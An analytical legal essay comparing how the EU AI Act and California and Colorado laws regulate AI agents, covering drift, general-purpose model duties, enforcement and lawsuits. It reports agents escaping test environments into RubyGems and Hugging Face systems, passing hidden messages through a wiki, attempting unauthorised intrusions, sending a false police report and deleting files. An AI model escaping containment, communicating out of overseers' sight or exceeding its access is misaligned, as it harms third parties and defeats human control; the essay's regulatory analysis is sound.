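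The habit also exists at only one employer. With 300 customers, the firm may soon have 300 agents with different memories but a single assessment. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act has no criterion for when two systems in use at the same time count as the same one. Ferrario proposes comparing their function, the standards they must meet to be trustworthy and how well they meet them. This could help a regulator decide whether test results from one employer are good evidence about the agent at another. It seems too strict as a test of change over time, though, because even a small improvement in performance could create a new system. Under the Act, an improvement matters only if it affects compliance or changes the purpose.

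### Approving changes before they happen

American medical device law has a more developed version of the exception for planned changes. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had statutory power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. In guidance on AI devices finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It also asks whether the changes will be automatic and whether they will differ between sites.

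A similar plan for the hiring agent could let it learn a recruiter's preferences among ten listed skills, and require both the monthly ranking test and a return to the previous memory if the results changed too much. The local-applicant habit would fall outside the plan, and the test might catch it.

The main difference is who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas the provider of a hiring agent approves its own plan, and a regulator may first see it after something goes wrong. Article 43 lets the Commission introduce outside assessment for such systems by delegated act, but it must consider whether there are enough assessors. The FDA's approach also works best when the output is easy to measure. A manufacturer can state how many tumours its scanner software must detect after an update, but it is harder to state how well an agent must judge applicants.

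Even a sound plan for updating one system can cause problems in another. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the rating to set alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but it also changes what a "high-risk" rating means. The ward system may then work less well, although nobody has changed it. An agent that relies on other companies' tools could have the same problem whenever one of those tools changes.

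### Tools the provider has never seen

In a 2025 article on the European Law Blog, Jones argued that the AI Act is "structurally inadequate" for agents that choose third-party tools on their own across national borders. Jones's main concern is that responsibility is split among the companies involved, so none of them fully knows what the agent decided, where data went or whether the agent complied with the law. *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*, Donnelly's post for the compliance software company Enzai, summarizes this argument and replies to it.

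Donnelly also raises a dilemma about whether an agent's call to a new service is a substantial modification. If every such call counts, the provider must constantly reassess the agent, which is absurd, but if none counts, the agent can gain risky abilities that nobody has assessed. The definition allows a middle course because it depends on what the provider planned. Nannini and colleagues conclude that choosing from a documented and tested list of tools is not a substantial modification. The provider might also assess a category of services in advance, such as translation services that keep no data, and use separate software to block everything else.

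Responsibility is harder to settle when the hiring agent finds a tool itself, such as an online translator for an application in Polish. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies a tool for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The legislature rewrote the provision in July 2026, but it kept the written agreement and extended the requirement to AI models. Publicly available free and open-source tools are exempt. The translator's supplier may not know that its tool has become part of a hiring system. The agent could perhaps accept the website's standard terms for the firm, but such terms rarely include the information or access that the firm would need.

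Donnelly replies that standards and guidance can adapt many of the duties, but accepts that the law will probably need amending to deal with suppliers that do not know an agent is using their tools. Donnelly thus concedes much of Jones's case about open-ended tool use. For a hiring agent, however, an approved list of suppliers, like the one the AEPD recommends, would make written agreements possible.

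### Can an agent with memory comply?

A provider that cannot detect when its agent leaves the assessed range of behaviour cannot show that it meets the duties on logs, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. Nannini and colleagues therefore conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently comply. They wrote in April 2026, before the July amendment postponed those duties, so their conclusion is better read as a warning about what providers must fix before the duties start.

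It also applies only to drift that nobody can trace. The minimum approach they describe has providers save versions of the agent's state, continuously compare its behaviour with the behaviour that was assessed, set up automatic alerts and keep a written procedure for deciding when a change is substantial. They doubt that anyone has published adequate methods for evaluating drift when several agents work together. Drift is easier to evaluate in a single hiring agent, since the firm can keep retesting it with the same applications.

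One reply is that the duties can still apply to an agent that changes because they mostly describe results. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate" with the risk, which leaves room for methods not yet invented in 2024. Donnelly sees Article 14 as an invitation for standard-setters to specify checkpoints, audit trails and limits on what an agent may do. This flexibility is a good answer to the claim that the Act requires an agent never to change, but it is less help to a provider that needs to know how much drift is acceptable, especially while the technical standards are late. It also cannot excuse a provider that failed to notice a change that broke the rules.

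The firm could avoid much of the difficulty by letting the agent learn only through new releases. It would collect recruiters' corrections, test a new version, decide whether the changes were substantial and then give every customer the same update. Between updates, the agent would keep only what it needed for the current vacancy. Recruiters would have to wait for the next release before their corrections took effect, but in hiring that seems a reasonable trade for knowing which system the firm has tested.

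## Do the EU's rules for general-purpose models cover the risks of agents?

The hiring agent runs on a model built by an AI laboratory, and the EU AI Act regulates that model separately. The laboratory's duties depend on what the model can do, whatever customers use it for, so they could cover dangers that no list of sensitive uses includes, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers. Several agents did this in 2026 while their developers were still testing them, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies during testing.

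### Why the Act has two sets of rules

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated only AI systems and assumed that each would have a particular purpose. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while the legislature was still negotiating. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains that the launch undermined two assumptions, because ChatGPT could do many tasks and OpenAI could supply the model behind it to other companies for their own products.

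The legislature could still have put all the responsibility on companies that sell finished systems. Those companies objected that they could not take responsibility for risks in someone else's model. Model providers replied that the risks arose only once somebody built a system with the model. Legislators did not want the two groups blaming each other, and they believed that some risks came from the model itself, however people used it. So they added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the Commission enforces through its AI Office.

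The EU's definition of a general-purpose model is largely technology-neutral, because it depends on how general and capable the model is, regardless of how its provider brings it to market. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release, which matters a great deal for agents in testing.

The Act is technology-specific where it uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations to identify models that pose systemic risk. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission. It may argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests, but under the Act such arguments should succeed only "exceptionally". The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23, as one sign that a model is general-purpose.

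### What the threshold misses

A common rule of thumb is that training computation equals six times the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text would put it above the threshold. Connecting the finished model to a web browser, a lasting memory and a company's bank account requires no further training, so its training computation stays the same even though it can do far more damage.

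Supporters of the threshold reasonably argue that more computation has generally produced more capable models, and that the amount of computation is known early and outsiders can check it. Meyers and colleagues answer that developers increasingly improve models in other ways. One is distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one to give similar results. The smaller model may fall below the threshold but inherit the dangers of the larger one. The Commission treats the smaller model as part of the original if the same provider made both, but not if another company made the smaller one.

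Meyers and colleagues suggest that counting users would be more neutral and harder to manipulate. This would work for a chatbot that gives millions of people bad advice, but less well for agents, because a laboratory can run a dangerous agent before it has any customers.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. These criteria describe an agent much better than a count of operations does, but they take longer to apply because the Commission has to find and assess the model.

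Meyers and colleagues expect the threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience. That seems realistic while few companies build such models. Annex XIII is less useful when a laboratory supplies a model with no tools and a software firm adds a dozen. The Commission can designate the laboratory's model, but it has no similar power over the firm's agent.

### Loss of control and the Code of Practice

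The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce large-scale risks but gives little detail about how. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks and mentions agents as one use of general-purpose models.

The 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, supplies much of the detail. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and must test for abilities such as working autonomously and using tools. If the risk is too high, they must add safeguards or hold the model back. They must also protect the model's weights from theft, including theft by the model itself. The Code's suggested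 safeguards include ways to identify agents and special protocols for communication between them.

These commitments address agents more directly than the high-risk rules do, partly because the drafters finished the Code in July 2025, when companies were already selling agents. The reporting rules suit agents less well. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

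In spring 2026, OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the Code's deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and that this incident was not clearly either. A regulator worried about loss of control would want to know that agents had found their own way to communicate, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI eventually filed a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not say when.

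### Between the model and the agent

In April 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). Such a system can serve many purposes because it contains a general-purpose model, a definition that fits the general office assistant well.

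Meyers and colleagues call this category underdeveloped. The few provisions on it mostly concern supervision and cooperation with providers of high-risk systems. The strictest duties in the general-purpose chapter apply to the laboratory that develops the model, and the Act has no class of systemic-risk agents whose providers have additional duties.

Suppose an office assistant runs on a model below the threshold and repeatedly deletes customers' files. The software firm must inform the authorities only if it has reason to believe that the assistant endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The model's provider has no specific duty to monitor or report incidents. The provider of a model that poses systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the Act does not require it to warn other firms that use the same model. The Act also does not require the software firm to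 tell the model's provider what went wrong.

Meyers and colleagues trace such gaps to an assumption that one company makes a model, another builds a system and a third uses it. But an agent may combine several models and call on new services during a single task. Meyers and colleagues propose "value-chain neutrality", meaning the law should not favour one way of dividing the work. They accept that making one company mainly responsible before release can avoid duplicate assessments, but they want every company to share the information others need to deal with an incident after release.

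The Gmail and SkypeOut cases support the paper's general point, because both depended on which company in a chain did what. (The paper wrongly says that the old telecoms definition excluded internet calls such as Skype's; the Court of Justice held that it covered SkypeOut.) A duty to share information would help with the deleted files, but it would not settle who has to repair the assistant, and competing companies would have reason to share as little as possible.

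Commentators also disagree about who should do most to control an agent. Staes-Polet, in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on research by the non-profit The Future Society, emphasises model providers because of their resources and technical expertise. Meyers and colleagues put more weight on the deployer, which sets the agent's goals and permissions. Each view is right about a different danger, since the provider is best placed to discover that its model tends to evade restrictions, while an employer that deploys the agent knows that it can open the payroll account.

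### What the AI Office can do

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine them until 2 August 2026, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same as for breaching the transparency duties.

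Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials evaluating a model can ask for its weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. They can require at least as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. They can also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model, which should let them test an agent partway through a task. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm and preliminary evidence of an infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

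The July 2026 amendment also made the AI Office solely responsible for some systems. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the office supervises a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. For these systems, it can carry out on-site inspections, accept binding commitments and impose fines. The exceptions include certain high-risk uses, law enforcement and the administration of justice.

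The AI Office therefore supervises a general assistant that OpenAI builds on its own model. If an independent firm builds an identical assistant on the same model, a national authority normally supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises only the model. This spares a laboratory from dealing with 27 national authorities about one product, but it is hard to reconcile with value-chain neutrality because the choice of regulator depends on whether the same company provides both the model and the assistant.

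The AI Office may also be too small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The policy organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

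In May 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In July, OpenAI agents entered Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Anthropic and Google have also disclosed that their models entered other organisations' systems during tests.

Earlier disputes about agents and the Act were mostly about how to classify agents and how well the rules fit them, but these incidents put the Act's coverage in doubt. Product law concentrates on products already on the market, because a product still in development is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the workshop. Article 2(8) follows this approach and excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. However, an agent that can reach the internet may harm outsiders on its first day of testing. The exclusion therefore rests on a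 hidden technical assumption, much like those that Birnhack found in privacy law.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), also quotes his view that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having entered service.

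The Commission has given two different answers. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the AI Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In a statement for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it went further, saying that systemic-risk duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

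If the duties start with pre-training, the AI Office can ask, before anything goes wrong, how a provider isolates its tests. The provider would have no duty under the Act to prevent an escape if the Act applied only afterwards. The Commission's comparison with a virus laboratory supports starting the duties at pre-training, because a laboratory has to follow safety rules while the virus is still inside.

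The text partly supports each side. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and a recital states that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But Article 2(8) makes no exception for such models, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development. A recital can help a court interpret these provisions but cannot override them.

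Article 2(8) keeps "testing in real world conditions" within the Act. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition is a poor fit for an agent that gets out of a test environment its developer meant to keep it in.

The most defensible reading is probably that once a provider releases a model in the EU, the Commission can examine how it managed risks during development, including any escape before release. On that reading, the Commission could not do this for a model the provider never releases. The exclusion covers only work before release, so it does not protect every test. Stan reports that the Hugging Face incident involved two models, including OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI could not easily rely on the exclusion for it.

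### The Commission's questions to the laboratories

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

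Virkkunen described the Commission's requests to the Scientific Panel on 9 October, at a special meeting about loss of control. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. It is therefore already asking about containment, even though its official said that it would not enforce the Act during testing.

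In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews. Uuk notes that the Commission also wants information about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the Act, although a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny.

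The Commission may find it easier to pursue OpenAI for the missing report on RubyGems than for the escape. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required. Meyers and colleagues describe the reporting duty as covering serious incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use. OpenAI could argue that Article 2(8) still excludes models in testing, but it notified the EU of the later Hugging Face incident under the same Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Because the failure to report began before the AI Office could impose fines, the Commission might also have to show that it continued after 2 August.

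Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but requires more political backing, money and technical expertise. He may be right about resources, but he describes the power to restrict or recall as applying to models "placed on the EU market", which leaves the problem of testing unsolved.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation. He told Soares that EU liability law for defective products raises a similar issue, since manufacturers can argue in their defence that they lost control of a product unwillingly. Gori asks whether an AI company need only say that it did not want an incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. Examining prevention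 makes more sense, because no laboratory wants its agents to escape, and regulators can inspect how well a laboratory contained them.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restrictions among the Act's strongest tools but points out that a provider can say it has shut down one model and moved to another. A recall also has no effect on a model that hasn't been released. Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code and clarifying which safeguards regulators could require. One such safeguard might be restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem.

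Such a restriction would suit agents in testing because it limits what they can reach, whether or not the model is on sale. The AI Office would need a legal basis to order it before release. The office would also have to check that it worked, since the models that reached Hugging Face had first broken out of an environment that OpenAI considered secure.

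## How do AI laws outside the EU treat agents?

The EU AI Act regulates AI as a product, so lawyers can argue about whether it applies to a model in testing. California instead has one law on companion chatbots and another on liability for harm, and Colorado has a law on the use of AI in decisions that affect people's lives. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, he relied on rules about business conduct and public nuisance that long predate AI agents.

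### A law for companions

California's *CA SB243*, passed in 2025, defines artificial intelligence much as the EU does. An agent easily meets that definition, but the law's duties apply only to a "companion chatbot", an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition of a companion chatbot also mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over many conversations.

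The definition refers to what a system is capable of, so it may cover the hiring agent even though the agent chats very little and its employer did not buy it for companionship. A language model that can write a tactful rejection can probably also console someone, so the exclusions matter. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter quote them in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*. They cover bots "used only for" purposes such as customer service, technical assistance and a business's operations. The hiring agent fits the last of these.

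A household agent that pays bills and books the dentist is harder to classify, because it does not serve a business. Its provider might rely on the exclusion for "productivity and analysis related to source information". If "related to source information" qualifies "productivity" as well as "analysis", booking a dentist is probably outside the exclusion. The Supreme Court had to settle the same kind of grammatical question about autodiallers. The exclusion also covers only bots used "only" for the excluded purposes, so an office assistant may fall outside it if an employee talks to it about her divorce.

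Even if SB 243 covers the household agent, it does little to regulate the agent's actions. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims describes duties on transparency, safety and reporting, with more protection for children and for people who express suicidal thoughts. These duties don't help an owner whose agent pays the same bill five times. Most of them have applied since January 2026, and annual reports start in July 2027.

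New York passed a similar law earlier in 2025. It refers to a chatbot's ability to remember its user and to start conversations unprompted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. An agent with lasting memory may do both without serving as a companion. California's law omits these features, which the Forum thinks makes its definition slightly broader.

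Legislators have since concentrated on children. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills in September, including limits on chatbot sessions. A session limit makes sense for a child talking to a chatbot, but not for an agent that works overnight without talking to anyone. SB 243 was written out of concern about emotional harm, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not fitting agents. But a law that names chatbots does not cover the same model when it is used mostly to act.

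### Colorado starts again with the decision

Colorado's 2024 AI Act resembled the EU's in regulating "high-risk" AI systems. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a law that repealed and replaced it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The repeal followed months of legal and political pressure, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had called the original law "excessive State regulation". The AI developer x.AI challenged it in court in April, and the Justice Department intervened on x.AI's side. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the lawsuit could delay it.

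Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output, such as a ranking or a score, that helps someone make a decision about an individual. It does not use the term "artificial intelligence" to set its scope. Unlike the EU definition, it does not require the software to infer anything, so a script that applies hand-written rules can qualify.

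The exclusions are more technology-specific, covering products such as calculators, firewalls, spell-checkers and databases. Spreadsheets are excluded only if they require human analysis and do not use machine learning or language models, but databases are excluded without any such condition. A company could therefore build an agent into a database and claim the exclusion. A court would probably look at what the product does, but the drafters could easily have prevented the argument by adding a similar condition for databases.

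The duties apply when the technology materially influences a "consequential decision", which the law defines as a "decision, determination, or action" that affects someone's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The word "action" makes the definition easier to apply to agents. Sending a rejection letter is an action about the applicant whether the letter is an output of the model or an effect of that output, so nobody has to settle that question, as they might under the EU AI Act.

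A ranking has a material influence if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. Applied to the hiring agent, the text probably gives these results:

| What the agent does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the applicants for a recruiter | Yes | The ranking affects who gets an interview |
| Rejects the lowest 190 on its own | Yes | The action denies them the job |
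| Sends letters after a recruiter has independently chosen | No | It only communicates a decision |
| Schedules the interviews | No | Routine scheduling, if it does not affect selection |
| Files an application as spam | Probably not | The law excludes spam filtering |

The last result is awkward because an applicant loses the job whether the agent ranks her 200th or her CV goes into the spam folder. In the spam case, she may have no remedy because of a provision evidently meant for ordinary mail filters.

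### What the employer must do

One of the hardest cases under the EU AI Act is a general assistant that is told to clear an inbox and, without being asked, ranks the job applications in it. Colorado's law handles this case rather well. The employer's duties depend mainly on whether the ranking influenced who got the job, not on who changed the system's purpose. The employer could argue that it never "used" the assistant for hiring, but the definition does not require that the employer intended that use.

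A provider might point to an exclusion for technology that answers questions, makes recommendations or generates content in ordinary language. That exclusion applies only if nobody markets, configures or intends the technology for consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. The exclusion fits a chatbot fairly well, but it should not protect an assistant that sorts the inbox and sends rejections, because that assistant does more than provide content.

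The employer must tell applicants in advance that it uses such technology, although a prominent public notice is enough. The employer in the inbox example can therefore post the notice before it knows exactly what its assistant will do. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain the technology's role in plain language and say how to ask for more information. The applicant can then ask how to correct personal data and request a human review, as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

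The law requires the reviewer to have authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. She also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind that output, so if the agent has saved a note that the recruiter prefers local applicants, she needs to know about it. The employer must keep records for three years. The law suggests including version numbers and changelogs, but two agents running the same version can rank people differently if they have different memories.

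That saved note is probably not an "intentional and substantial modification" under Colorado law, which requires a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. In the EU, saving notes like it would probably require a new assessment. The difference matters less because Colorado does not require an assessment before release, and rejected applicants have the same rights regardless of what the agent has learned since then.

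These rights help only one applicant at a time. A rejected applicant will not learn from her letter that hardly anyone from her side of the city reached the top ten. She could sue under Colorado's discrimination laws, and the court would divide fault between the developer and the employer, but she would first have to suspect a pattern. The EU requires companies to test for bias and monitor the system after release, which is meant to uncover such patterns if companies comply.

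The software firm's duties in Colorado still depend heavily on its sales material and contracts. It must describe the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations only if it marketed, configured or contracted the agent for consequential decisions. An employer that uses an email assistant for hiring therefore has duties that the firm does not. The employer can at least carry out these duties, because it must write letters and arrange reviews, whereas the EU AI Act may require it to document software it did not build. But the employer has to pass on only the technical information it receives from the developer, so the applicant may not learn much.

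Colorado's list of covered domains leaves different gaps from the EU's. It includes leases, so the law protects a tenant whom an AI agent rejects because of the tone of her emails. The employment provision applies only where an employer-employee relationship is possible, so it does not protect a self-employed plumber, whom the Commission's draft guidelines might protect. Because the law concerns personal data and decisions about individuals, it does not apply when an agent orders twenty pallets of paper or deletes a company's files.

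Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 companies will normally get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, and may clarify what counts as material influence by adding examples and presumptions. This gives the state a way to deal with new kinds of agent without another statute. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

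### "The AI did it" is no defence

California's AB 316 applies to agents when someone sues over harm they allegedly caused. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill added, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the *California Tech Legislation Roundup* by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, which gives misdiagnosis and defamation as examples of harm.

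AB 316 uses the same definition of AI as SB 243, so it does not cover software that only follows hand-written rules. That omission matters little here, because a company would struggle to persuade a judge that its own script had acted autonomously.

Suppose an accountant's agent deletes a client's tax records while tidying a shared drive, and the client sues both the accountant and the firm that built the agent. Under AB 316, neither can argue in defense that nobody told the agent to delete the records. But AB 316 does not itself make them liable. The client still needs a legal claim, such as negligence or breach of contract, and the defendants can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability.

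The software firm cannot say that the agent acted on its own, but it can still make much the same argument by saying that no reasonable developer would have predicted the deletion. A judge will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability is really the forbidden defence. The judge could sensibly ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact steps that led to it. Even if nobody foresaw how the agent would choose those particular files, any developer can foresee that an agent with permission to delete files may delete the wrong ones.

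Like the American rules on electronic contracts, AB 316 gives companies a reason to limit what their agents can do but does not prescribe a particular safeguard. It helps only people who know about the harm and can afford to sue, which usually excludes rejected job applicants.

### California sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed his case against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance. That law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A public nuisance is interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

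Neither ground depends on whether an AI system is a product, what its intended purpose is, or whether anyone has released it, so the dispute over the EU AI Act's exclusion for testing has no direct counterpart here. Bonta can treat the testing itself as the business practice that put the public at risk.

He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This answers the argument about foreseeability that AB 316 leaves open. He also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. That may be a good complaint about fairness, but it does not help OpenAI show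 that the danger was unforeseeable.

The allegation that OpenAI misled the public is probably the more conventional part of the case. Bonta says the company promised secure test environments and constant oversight while its agents were escaping. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. A court can compare a company's statements with its conduct without understanding much about agents. But a company that promised less would be less exposed to this claim, even if its tests were just as dangerous.

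The nuisance claim addresses the danger itself, but it is less certain to succeed. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company's servers is a private injury, not an interference with a public right. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments threaten anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. He also describes other attacks, including some on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, so the court can look beyond the attack on Hugging Face.

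The penalties may be modest. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements separately for each user. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations. The state's request for an order requiring OpenAI to change how it works matters more to the public.

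A judge could order better isolation or monitoring, but would lack a regulator's technical staff. Getting information is also a problem. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The EU's AI Office has clearer powers to inspect a model, if the AI Act applies to that model.

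California has a law specifically for AI laboratories, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to EPIC, it requires developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state. Legislators removed several testing and safety requirements before passing it, so general law matters more in disputes about whether a test was safe.

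In a separate case, four nonprofit groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that companies' agents tried to enter computer systems without authorisation and that one sent the Philadelphia police a false report. The complaint defines an "agent" in a footnote, using OpenAI's description. The groups needed the definition to explain the facts to the judge, because the Unfair Competition Law does not depend on it.

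### The wording that needed no change

California was able to bring a case involving agents under its general rules on business conduct and public nuisance without amending them. These rules also apply to laboratories' testing, where the EU AI Act's coverage is least certain. The court has not decided whether OpenAI broke them, so there is better evidence that the rules cover agents than that they suit them. A laboratory can learn very little about how to isolate an agent from the words "unfair" and "nuisance".

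Colorado's law gives companies much clearer instructions, and its focus on decisions and actions suits agents that affect people's jobs or homes. It is weaker evidence that neutral wording lasts, because legislators wrote it in 2026, when companies were already selling agents. In the hiring case, Colorado's approach would protect applicants better. But it would not cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers, so a state would still need the older law.

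## What can amendments and delegated acts change?

California sued OpenAI under existing rules, but where the EU AI Act suits agents badly, the EU has to change it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend any part of the Act. The Commission can change certain parts by delegated act unless Parliament or the Council objects. Parliament and the Council have amended the Act once, in July 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any delegated act under the Act by early December.

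### An amendment in 250 days

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). Members of the European Parliament voted on 26 March for the changes in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to AI Governance Handbook's *EU AI Act* (2026). Parliament and the Council approved the agreement in June. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal, whereas the original Act took more than three years.

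The negotiators had to finish before 2 August, when the high-risk duties were due to start. They finished six days early, partly because the amendment took effect three days after publication instead of the original Act's twenty. They also left most of the Act's main choices unchanged. An amendment about agents would have no such deadline and would have to settle questions on which the Commission and its critics disagree, so it could easily take longer.

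*Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* reports that the high-risk duties were postponed by 16 months for the sensitive uses in Annex III and by 12 months for regulated products. For some agents the delay could last much longer. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The legislature postponed that cut-off date too. According to a recital in the amending regulation, selling one unit before the cut-off also protects later units of the same type and model. A software firm that first sells its hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk duties. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

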